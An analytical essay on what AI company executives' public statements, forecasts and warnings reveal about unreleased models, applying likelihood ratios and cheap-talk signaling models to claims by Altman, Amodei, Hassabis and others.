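# What AI executives' public statements reveal about unreleased models

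## Claims about models the public cannot test

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, work with each new model for some time before they release it, so their staff know what it can do before outsiders do. Their executives continue to make public statements during that time. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written since 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Investors, officials and journalists have to decide how much they can learn from such remarks about models they cannot try.

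The gap between what insiders and outsiders know may well widen. The central premise of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, is that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them. Outside testing does little to close the gap. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that most company safety policies, and most past work by outside evaluators such as METR, focus on the period before a model's public release. A model that a company keeps for its own use may therefore never face an outside test.

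According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking skills could reach the "critical" level on its own risk scale. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. For a while, OpenAI's leaders knew something important about the state of AI that their listeners could not find out for themselves.

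An *unreleased capability* is an ability that a company's internal model has and no publicly available model has. A *capability surge* is a rapid rise in what the internal models can do, before outsiders can see it. Every company that trains models continuously has some unreleased capability most of the time. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a surge is under way.

### Forecasts, internal claims, hints and warnings

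Executives' statements about advanced AI come in four kinds, and they differ in what a listener could ever check.

Forecasts sometimes come with a date. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that in October 2025 Altman set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The public can check in March 2028 whether OpenAI has met the goal, though Altman also said that OpenAI itself would define what the phrase means.

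An executive's claim about a model the company already has is true or false when the executive makes it. Fortune reported that Altman has said OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, but could not release them because it lacked the infrastructure. Only people at OpenAI could have checked that comparison, and they could have done so quickly by running the models side by side.

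A hint leaves the audience to infer a claim that the speaker hasn't made. In January 2025 OpenAI employees posted teasers about coming models, and some fans took them as a sign that the company had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Altman told the fans to lower their expectations, but the employees had nothing to retract because none of them had claimed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

Warnings are forecasts of harm. They deserve separate treatment because they do not sound like advertising, even though they also imply that the speaker's product is powerful. In September 2026, *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026), an interview with Altman, reported that some of the most powerful people in AI were warning of more ominous AI behaviour within weeks or months.

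Real statements mix these types. A forecast may rest on a hint about what the speaker has seen at work, and a warning may contain a claim about a model that already exists. Executives say outright that an unreleased capability exists only when they make an internal claim, which they do less often and more vaguely than the headlines suggest. The two best-known statements in the field show this when read closely.

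### "We know how to build AGI"

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it".

Altman's word "confident" describes a state of mind, so it would be false only if he had not felt confident, which no outsider can check. "Know how to build" could mean that OpenAI had a complete method and lacked only chips and money, or that its researchers saw a line of work they expected to succeed, with problems still to solve. Altman did not claim to have built anything, and he gave no date, as VentureBeat (2025) noted at the time.

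The weaker reading fits better. Near the top of the same post, Altman writes that there is "still so much we don't know". He later told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days afterwards called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He conceded that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", which means that OpenAI did not yet know how to build it. (techyes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi* reproduces the exchange.)

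The qualifier is looser still, because OpenAI has understood AGI in several ways:

- In 2018 it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- VentureBeat quotes a second company definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".
- BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* describes a third, agreed with OpenAI's investor Microsoft: AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

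A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the others. A very profitable coding assistant might not outperform people at most jobs, and a system that is smarter than people in conversation might not be autonomous. Altman has not treated any of the definitions as binding. Windows Central reported that he said of AGI on a podcast, "we never defined that", and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by". A month before *Reflections*, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", a remark TIME cited alongside the post. This may mean he has a fairly low bar for AGI in mind.

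Even with access to a model, the public could not test every claim about it. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI Snake Oil, a newsletter sceptical of AI hype, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, where an explosion left no doubt that the builders had succeeded. It argues that OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI describes the state of the world rather than a property of a model. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on which experiments people allow it to run, so no laboratory test could settle the question. AGI was still a matter of opinion when GPT-6 Astra went on sale: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached it, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In July 2026 Altman had gone further and said that the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding,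 was already here. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who disagreed, but it is hard to say what observation would prove either of them wrong.

Two other sentences in *Reflections* are also hard to test, though they look more testable. Altman believed that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". The word "may" keeps this from being a fair forecast, because a year in which no agent changed anything would not contradict him. He was also "pretty confident" that within a few years "everyone will see what we see". This is the only place where he implies private knowledge, and he does not say what he sees.

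Economists call this kind of statement *cheap talk*, meaning a claim that the speaker can make without expense, that nobody can check at the time, and that binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be sincere and true. Futurism read the post as another OpenAI pitch to investors. That may be right, but the wording would be just as hard to check if Altman had nothing to sell.

### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

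Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" is much more exact. It summarizes six properties of what he calls "powerful AI", each of which suggests a test. He lists them in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an October essay on the good that AI might do, where he avoids the term "AGI" as imprecise and loaded with hype.

| What powerful AI is or can do | What would show that a given model falls short |
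|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; proves unsolved theorems, writes extremely good novels, builds difficult software from scratch | Failure on the theorems or the software. Judges may differ about the novels, and Amodei gives no full list of fields |
| Uses text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet as a remote worker does, with more skill than the most capable humans | Losing to top professionals at the same remote tasks |
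| Works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where needed | Breaking down on tasks whose length for a human is known |
| Has no body, but controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Failing to run a laboratory procedure |
| Can run as millions of copies on the hardware that trained it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Too few chips, or copies that run too slowly |
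| Copies work separately or join up as human colleagues would | Large teams of copies that get no more done than small ones |

Most of these tests need access to the model, but outsiders can estimate the number of copies a company could run from its chips and power supply. Once a model is on sale, anyone can also test it against parts of the list. For example, Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers, which is relevant to the first row. AI Snake Oil objects that Amodei's list doesn't separate what a system can do from what people let it do. Ordering materials or directing experiments depends on permission as well as skill, so a company could have a model that is as intelligent as the first row requires but isn't allowed to take the actions in the second. This is a weakness in the definition, but having no fixed definition would be a bigger one.

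In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. Read strictly, this gives an earliest date but no latest one, so only an arrival before 2026 would have refuted it. He then sets timing aside, assumes that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon, and considers what would happen in the five to ten years after that. The essay's other date, about 2027, is when he expected computing clusters to be large enough to run the millions of copies.

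In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on the risks, Amodei (2026) repeats the definition and says that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. He presents this as a restatement of what he wrote before, but counting from January 2026, the earliest date has moved from 2026 to 2027. He now also makes a firmer forecast, with "a decent chance" of arrival within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few, though he gives no number for either. If 2030 passed without anything like the system in the table, that would still count against the "very strong chance", while no comparable outcome would count against Altman's sentence.

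Press coverage dropped much of this care. Amodei had written of a decent chance, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his "strong belief that within a year or two, we will face" the country of geniuses. He had asked readers to suppose that such a country appeared around 2027 with, say, 50 million people in it. The headline of *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead attributed to him the claim that every AI cluster *will* have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Inferences from an executive's choice of words therefore have to start from the executive's own text.

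Amodei says very little about Anthropic's unreleased models. His 2024 essay came out while the company was looking for investors, as The Decoder remarked, but its opening pages, which define powerful AI and predict when it will arrive, make no claim about an unreleased model. His 2026 essay comes closer, saying that AI already produces much of the code at Anthropic and is speeding up work on the next generation. These are internal claims that a person with access to the company's records could check. He also mentions "how even the next few months of models are shaping up" and says that he can feel the pace of progress from inside, but these hints include no measurement that would show whether a surge is under way.

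### How far a statement should move a listener

Suppose that an executive does make a plain boast about what the company has in hand. How much should it change an outsider's mind? The tool for answering this is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the statement is if the capability exists, divided by how probable it is if it does not. To use it, a listener takes the odds of a surge before hearing the statement and multiplies them by the ratio:

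odds after = odds before × P(statement if surge) ÷ P(statement if no surge)

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the executive speaks, a listener puts the chance of a capability surge at 10%, or odds of 1:9. The executive is 90% likely to boast if there is a surge and 70% likely to boast if there is none, because executives in this industry often boast anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, so a boast raises the odds of a surge from 1:9 to 1:7 and the chance from 10% to 12.5%.

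Suppose there are 1,000 occasions on which executives might boast, and there is a surge on 100 of them. Executives boast on 90 of the 100 occasions with a surge and on 630 of the 900 without one, so 90 of the 720 boasts, or one in eight, come with a surge. If executives without a surge boasted only 10% of the time, they would make 90 boasts instead of 630, and the same boast would imply a 50% chance of a surge.

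A company that keeps training new models can truthfully say "We have models better than the one you can buy" on almost any day of the year. A listener learns almost nothing about a surge from this, because the company would have said it without one. The same goes for *Reflections*. OpenAI had announced the month before that it was testing a new reasoning model called o3, so the public already knew that something was coming. Altman's confidence could have rested on o3, on something stronger, or on a general faith in the company's methods. He may have been right about how research would lead to AGI in some years' time, even if OpenAI's unreleased models were ordinary when he wrote.

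The 70% figure almost entirely determines the result of the worked example. It is the rate at which executives boast when they have nothing special to boast about, and it depends on what they stand to gain by boasting.

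## Whether money and recruiting explain the claims

Critics of the AI industry would put that rate close to 100%. On their account, executives boast because boasting pays, so they would do it whatever their models could do. The argument runs in three steps:

1. Executives gain when people believe that their companies are close to very powerful AI.
2. They can overstate how close they are at no cost to themselves.
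3. Their statements therefore carry no information about what their companies have.

The third step amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1.

### What executives gain from being believed

The clearest gain from these claims is money, because predictions that AGI is near help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and power supply, as Barfield (2025) wrote in *Startups and academics clash*. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that presenting AGI as always about to arrive keeps investors paying for the infrastructure those companies need. It cites reporting on Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which reached a valuation of $30 billion within a year of his leaving OpenAI. Companies in other industries also talk more before they sell shares.

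Optimism and money clearly go together, but the forecasts may not be why investors put money in. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or $10 billion in 2025. An investor who saw those figures had a reason to invest even without believing the forecast of a "country of geniuses".

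Recruiting is harder to document. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists talent among the things that optimistic forecasts attract. This is plausible, but the influence may run the other way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies using them. That could explain why company leaders and academics sound so different. In an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

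An executive who chose the industry because he was optimistic about AI believes what he says. But outsiders can learn little about his latest model from his optimism, because he was optimistic before the model existed.

Executives also gain influence over policy. AI Now argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate, arguing that people would not solve climate change by themselves and that AGI had the best chance of doing so. People who believe AGI is near will find it hard to object to this argument.

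### Whether warnings of danger also sell

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks that even the executives' warnings that their products could be catastrophic are a sales pitch. He told Barfield that the companies' message amounts to "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves the public dependent on them. AI Now adds that talk of extinction makes flawed systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race with China.

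Altman has made the same accusation against a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic was letting only a few selected organisations use Claude Mythos, while warning of the model's hacking abilities. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Altman was not neutral, since OpenAI sells rival models, and the warning could be correct even if it was good for Anthropic's business. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone it shut out, which an advertisement would not require. Fortune also reported that month that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, thought Mythos's abilities called for urgent international cooperation.

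Most of the companies with the most AI to sell play down its danger, whereas they would advertise it if it helped sell AI in general. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the same year that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In September 2024, when OpenAI was raising far more money, he wrote an essay on the future of AI in which the only harm he named was disruption to jobs.

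Kersting may still be right about some warnings. But his account fits whatever executives say or don't say, since optimism and fear can both be called pitches, and silence could be a way of cultivating mystery. It therefore gives no reason to think that any particular statement is false.

### Whether overstatement costs anything

The second premise holds best for distant promises. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises so grand and far off that almost nobody can verify them now. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment after a short time, but a promise to transform civilisation at no particular date can attract money for much longer.

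Executives also seem to suffer little for contradicting themselves. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, sets statements from Anthropic and OpenAI beside what they later did or said. One entry pairs a statement that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as raising "the industry bar for intelligence". In another, Altman first says that a bad outcome would mean "lights out for all of us" and later that AGI would change the world much less than people think. Some entries are weaker, since a company can want regulation and still oppose a particular bill. But Anthropic's sales give no sign that customers minded the contradictions. The list gives the company's valuation as $18.4 billion, and by May 2026 its revenue alone was running at $30 billion a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),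 in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*.

Overstatement does carry some risk, though. Executives who exaggerate do so in front of staff who know what the models can do. A promise with a near date can be checked while the speaker still has the job, and a false statement in a securities filing can bring legal penalties. The premise therefore holds best for the vaguest statements, from which a listener would learn little anyway.

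### Reasons to understate

The marketing argument considers only the incentives to exaggerate. A company with a real surge would have several reasons to play it down:

- **Regulators.** Axios reported in July 2026 that Washington had intervened twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. A company that announces a leap in ability invites another intervention.
- **Rivals.** A boast tells competitors that something works and is worth copying. In his interview with Patel, Amodei repeatedly declined to give exact figures for Anthropic.
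- **Spies.** Foreign intelligence services have more reason to break into a company that says it is ahead.
- **Liability.** In April 2026 Fortune described Illinois as a battleground for OpenAI and Anthropic, as the state worked out who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI. An executive's remark that a model is dangerous could later turn up in court.
- **Public fear.** That month, after a firebombing that Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* counts among the escalating political violence over AI, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

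These reasons apply mainly to what a company has now, while investors and recruits respond to what it will have later. An executive who felt both pressures would talk freely about the next decade and say little about last month's training run. Amodei's essays largely fit this pattern, with long forecasts and brief hints about unreleased models.

If the reasons for secrecy are strong enough, a boast could even be evidence against a surge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company with a surge boasts 50% of the time because it would rather keep the secret, while a company without one boasts 70% of the time because it needs the attention. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71, so a boast lowers the chance of a surge from 10% to about 7%.

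This is the only kind of case in which a motive for boasting makes the boast evidence that the claim is false. Otherwise, if an executive would have made the claim whether or not it was true, his statement isn't evidence either way. Concluding that the claim is false requires a separate reason, such as a poor result on a public test.

### Leaders with similar incentives

Leaders in similar positions disagreed openly in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. If incentives alone decided what executives say, these leaders should have made similar claims. The table compares the remarks of Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with those of three leaders with other large businesses.

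| Leader | What he has said | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The world is already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence | AI products and outside investors |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years | AI products and outside investors |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI, which is five to ten years off | Google's search and advertising |
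| Sundar Pichai, Google | AI is more profound than fire or electricity, and will "one day" far exceed anything yet seen (2023) | Google's search and advertising |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will be smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 (said in April 2024) | His other companies; SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, then prepared to sell shares to the public |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016); he now wants Meta to build superintelligence | Advertising |

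The comparison gives the marketing argument some support. The two leaders whose companies depend on AI alone make bold claims about the near future, while Hassabis, whose employer doesn't need AGI, is more cautious. TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025), a summary of a technology podcast, distinguishes leaders who believe in AGI from leaders who need it, and puts Pichai among the believers who don't need it. But Meta could also survive a failed bet on AI, and Zuckerberg has still taken up superintelligence. Hassabis's company also sells models, and he would have gained something at Davos by matching his rivals' claims.

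Sceptics can also have a financial motive. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the same gathering that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He says this view made him unpopular at Meta. He left in November 2025 and founded a company to develop an alternative to these models, so he now has a commercial reason to hold that view.

Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares an essay by Altman with one by Amodei, both published in autumn 2024, and finds the same rhetorical techniques in each. Each man denies being a prophet while making prophecies, presents AGI as the natural next step in history, admits risks within an optimistic account, and makes his company seem indispensable without mentioning that it is a business. Because competitors have good reason to sound different, Barkett infers that the similarities come partly from the position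 both companies are in. But two essays are a small sample, and chief executives' essays about the future may all sound like this. Readers can learn more from the points on which the two men differ.

Altman and Amodei differ over what exists now. Altman has talked as though AGI were already becoming a thing of the past. Amodei told Patel in February 2026, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", and said that if anyone had a country of geniuses, everyone in Washington would know. Both men need to raise money, so that need cannot explain the difference. Altman's loose definition of AGI explains part of it. Amodei's denial is also mildly a *statement against interest*, meaning one that works against something the speaker is known to want, so it deserves more weight than a boast.

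### Beliefs older than the money

It is hard to attribute a belief to marketing if the person held it before he could profit from it. Shane Legg's often-cited forecast doesn't meet that condition. He said in a 2011 interview that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, barring disasters, but he had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and already had a company to promote.

An earlier forecast avoids this problem. Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from his time as a researcher at University College London, that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. A more careful calculation gave him 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90% chance of a date between 2018 and 2036. He relied on the growth of supercomputer speeds and on neuroscientists' findings about how the brain learns from rewards. Talking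 about AGI could harm a career at the time. In the comments, Legg said that most AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear that other academics would call them cranks.

His date has hardly moved since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now applies it to an agent that can handle the mental tasks most people perform. He expects full AGI, which would include feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later, between about 2031 and 2034. Hassabis, who requires AGI to match the highest human creativity, gives a similar forecast of about 2031 to 2036. The two colleagues seem to disagree about dates mostly because they define AGI differently.

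Legg is almost certainly sincere, but his record doesn't show that the rest of the industry is, and early believers were always the most likely people to found AI companies. His consistency also makes his forecast less informative about unreleased models. In 2009 he based it on supercomputer trends, and he would presumably repeat it whatever Google DeepMind had trained last month. A sincere forecast of this kind is therefore no better evidence of a surge than an advertisement.

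### Forecasts and capital

Investors sometimes use spending to judge whether executives believe what they say, since few companies would spend billions on something they did not believe in. Sarma and colleagues take the idea seriously. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

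They also explain why this is not independent confirmation. Many of the biggest spenders are also the companies making the boldest forecasts. A company may spend only because it dreads falling behind a rival that gets there first, and the largest technology companies have few comparably attractive uses for their cash. (The study has an independence problem of its own: models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which human researchers then checked and revised.)

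Treating a forecast and the investment it attracts as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a forecast and a large investment, if independent, would each double the odds that AGI is near. Together they would multiply the odds by four. But if investors put in the money only because they had heard the forecast, the investment adds no evidence, and the odds should only double. If a second group of investors sees the new data centres and concludes that insiders must know something, they are relying on the same forecast again.

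Money can also make a forecast come true. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said that his rule about the steady improvement of chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company expected its competitors to keep to the schedule. AI forecasts may work the same way by attracting the money and people needed to fulfil them. An executive whose forecast comes true may therefore have had no special knowledge when making it.

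### Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power

Spending is more useful as evidence when it seems to contradict what an executive says. In the February 2026 interview, Amodei told Patel that he was 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three. Yet Anthropic was spending less than some of its competitors. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American infrastructure in November 2025, while for 2026 alone Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Patel asked why a company that expected geniuses so soon would not want the biggest data centre it could get.

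Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but unsure how quickly the revenue would follow. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to order them well ahead. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion. He had therefore bought less computing power and accepted that Anthropic might not be able to serve everyone who wanted its models.

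On this reading, the purchases are consistent with the forecast. Someone who gives his own hunch even odds should not risk the company on it, and buying too much would destroy the company, while buying too little would lose it some sales.

Patel thought the caution made more sense if a country of geniuses was hard to build and a long way off. He said Amodei's position was compatible with that of someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars of value. He also doubted that slow customers mattered so much, because real geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research for Anthropic. Amodei answered that he did not hold the ten-year view and found it hard to imagine AI revenue staying below the trillions until 2030. He also said the industry was on course to spend trillions a year on computing power by 2028 or 2029. When Patel objected that this figure covered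 the whole industry, Amodei said Patel's figures for Anthropic were too small but would not give better ones.

The purchases cannot settle the matter, because they depend on both how soon Amodei expects the geniuses and how much risk of bankruptcy he will accept. Someone who firmly expected them soon but dreaded bankruptcy could sign the same contracts as a moderate sceptic who was less afraid of it. The purchases do count against the idea that Anthropic's leaders were sure of both the technology and the revenue by 2027. Amodei's answer was also partly salesmanship, since he presented Anthropic as the careful company and accused unnamed rivals of "just doing stuff because it sounds cool".

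Within three months Anthropic had run short of computing capacity. Amodei told a developer conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year and seen 80-fold, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*. The 80-fold figure is an annualised rate, which means revenue roughly tripled in one quarter, since four triplings make 81. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre built by Musk's xAI, which gave it 220,000 Nvidia chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it had also signed deals for up to ten gigawatts of capacity, half with Google and Broadcom and half with Amazon.

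Amodei's two accounts do not quite match, because in February he had said that his purchases would not cover a full tenfold rise. The shortage fits either reading, since he had warned of it and someone with longer timelines would also have bought too little. It also shows how little inside knowledge can help with forecasting. In February, halfway through the record quarter, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026. He got the direction wrong even though he had access to every model the company had, released or not.

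## Economic models of costless claims and of silence

According to the marketing argument, executives' claims carry no information because executives have a motive to exaggerate. Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s, and whether it holds depends on how strong the motive is. If an executive wants investors to think his model is slightly better than it is, his statements can still tell them a good deal, even if he faces no penalty for exaggerating. His statements tell them nothing if he wants them to think the model is the best in the world whether or not it is.

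### An informed speaker and a listener who acts

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker who knows a number t sends a message to a listener who doesn't, and the listener then takes an action a that affects them both. Here t can stand for the strength of a company's best internal model, from 0 (no better than the models on sale) to 1 (the strongest anyone thinks possible). The speaker is an executive, the listener is an investor, and a is the size of the investment on the same scale. Before hearing the message, the investor thinks every value of t is equally likely.

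The investor wants her investment, a, to match the model's strength, t, so her loss is (a − t)². The executive wants her to invest somewhat more, so his loss is (a − t − b)², where b is his bias. If b is 1/20, an executive whose model has a strength of 0.50 wants the investor to act as though it were 0.55. His words appear in neither formula, so they affect the losses only if they change how much she invests.

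Suppose the executive reports t exactly and the listener believes him. If the model is at 0.50, he would then do better to report 0.55. If she expects this and subtracts 0.05 from every report, he will add 0.10, and she will have to subtract more. The same happens with any bias, however small, so exact reports cannot last.

Rough reports can be credible. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone, the speaker in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains t. The speaker has no reason to exaggerate because the next message up would raise the listener's estimate too far. An executive who wants investors to think his model is 0.05 better than it is does not want them to think it is 0.4 better.

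With equal likelihoods and squared losses, two conditions fix the intervals:

1. An investor who learns only that t lies between two cut-offs does best to act on the midpoint.
2. An executive whose model stands exactly at a cut-off must be indifferent between the message below it and the message above it. Otherwise executives just to one side would switch.

Take three neighbouring cut-offs, t₀, t₁ and t₂. The message below t₁ leads to the action (t₀ + t₁)/2 and the message above it to (t₁ + t₂)/2. The executive at t₁ would like t₁ + b, so he is indifferent only if that point lies halfway between the two actions:

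t₁ + b = ½ × [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

Multiplying both sides by 4 and rearranging gives

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, the lengths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on must add up to 1, which gives L = 1/N − 2b(N − 1). L must be positive, so the executive can use N messages only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

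### The vagueness of the highest claims

For a bias of 1/20, that expression is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so the executive can use at most three. The lowest interval has length 1/3 − 1/5, or about 0.13, and the next two are about 0.33 and 0.53 long.

| Message | Strength of the model | Investor acts on |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Middle" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
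| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An executive with a model at 0.45 would like the investor to act on 0.50. The investor would act on 0.30 if he said "middle", which is 0.20 too low, and on 0.73 if he said "high", which is 0.23 too high. He truthfully says "middle" because it misses by slightly less.

The highest claim is also the vaguest. "Low" places the model within a band 0.13 wide, while "high" covers more than half the range. Executives just below a cut-off will avoid the message above it only if that message would lead to a bigger investment than they want, which requires its interval to be wide.

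If a capability surge means a model in the top tenth of the range, the investor puts its chance at 10% before she hears anything. Hearing "high" should raise that to 0.10 ÷ 0.53, or about 19%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, higher than the 1.29 in the earlier example of boasting, but the odds are still more than four to one against a surge.

The amount that can be communicated honestly falls quickly as the bias grows. The last column below shows the investor's uncertainty, measured by the variance of t (the average squared distance between t and her best guess).

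| Bias b | Most messages possible | Where the top message begins | Share of the uncertainty that talk removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.74 | 96% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When the bias, b, is 1/5, the executive can credibly say only whether his model is in the bottom tenth. Two distinct messages are possible only if b is less than 1/4. At or above that value, the lower of the two intervals disappears and only *babbling* remains, meaning that the executive's words have no connection with the facts and the investor ignores them.

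The direction of the bias matters as much as its size. Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) work through the same algebra for a listener who wants a higher action than the speaker does. This describes a company that would rather play its models down, to avoid regulators or spies. The intervals then get narrower toward the top instead of wider. For a bias of 1/20, the cut-offs fall at 0.53 and 0.87, so low claims are vague and "high" is precise. An investor who hears "high" from such a company should raise her estimate of a surge from 10% to 75%, compared with only 19% if the speaker were equally biased toward exaggeration.

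### Speakers who always want more

In Crawford and Sobel's model, even an executive who exaggerates wants the investor to respond only up to a point, but many speakers have no such limit. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007), a survey of the field, gives the example of a job applicant who wants the highest possible wage whatever his ability. If any message led to a higher wage, every applicant would send it, so employers learn nothing from what applicants say and pay them all the same.

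This is the marketing argument stated precisely. It applies to an AI executive who always wants more money from investors, which is probably close to true of many executives. The argument then holds when the executive and investors are the only parties. His statements can carry information only if something outside that conversation makes him unwilling to overstate, such as a second audience that reacts badly to the same claim or a later date on which investors learn the truth.

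Comparisons may also be credible. Sobel reports a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh that a speaker describing several separate qualities can, under certain conditions, credibly rank them even when he could not credibly state the level of any. An executive who wants the company's internal model to look good at everything has no special reason to lie about whether it is stronger at programming or biology, so that comparison may be more informative than a claim about the model's overall strength. But the result requires that listeners care about both subjects in similar ways. If investors care mainly about programming, the executive has a reason to rank it first.

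The literal wording of a message matters little in these economic models. Dean remarks that the speaker could use the names of football teams instead of numbers, because a message means whatever the speakers who send it have in common. "AGI" works in much the same way. If executives use the word regardless of what their internal models can do, a listener learns nothing about those models from it, even if each speaker has a definition in mind.

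Babbling is always a possible outcome, even when both sides want exactly the same thing. If investors ignore everything executives say, executives have no reason to choose their words with care, and investors are then right to ignore them. Crawford and Sobel showed, under further assumptions, that both sides would expect to do best in the outcome with the most messages. This is a reason to hope for that outcome, but it doesn't guarantee it.

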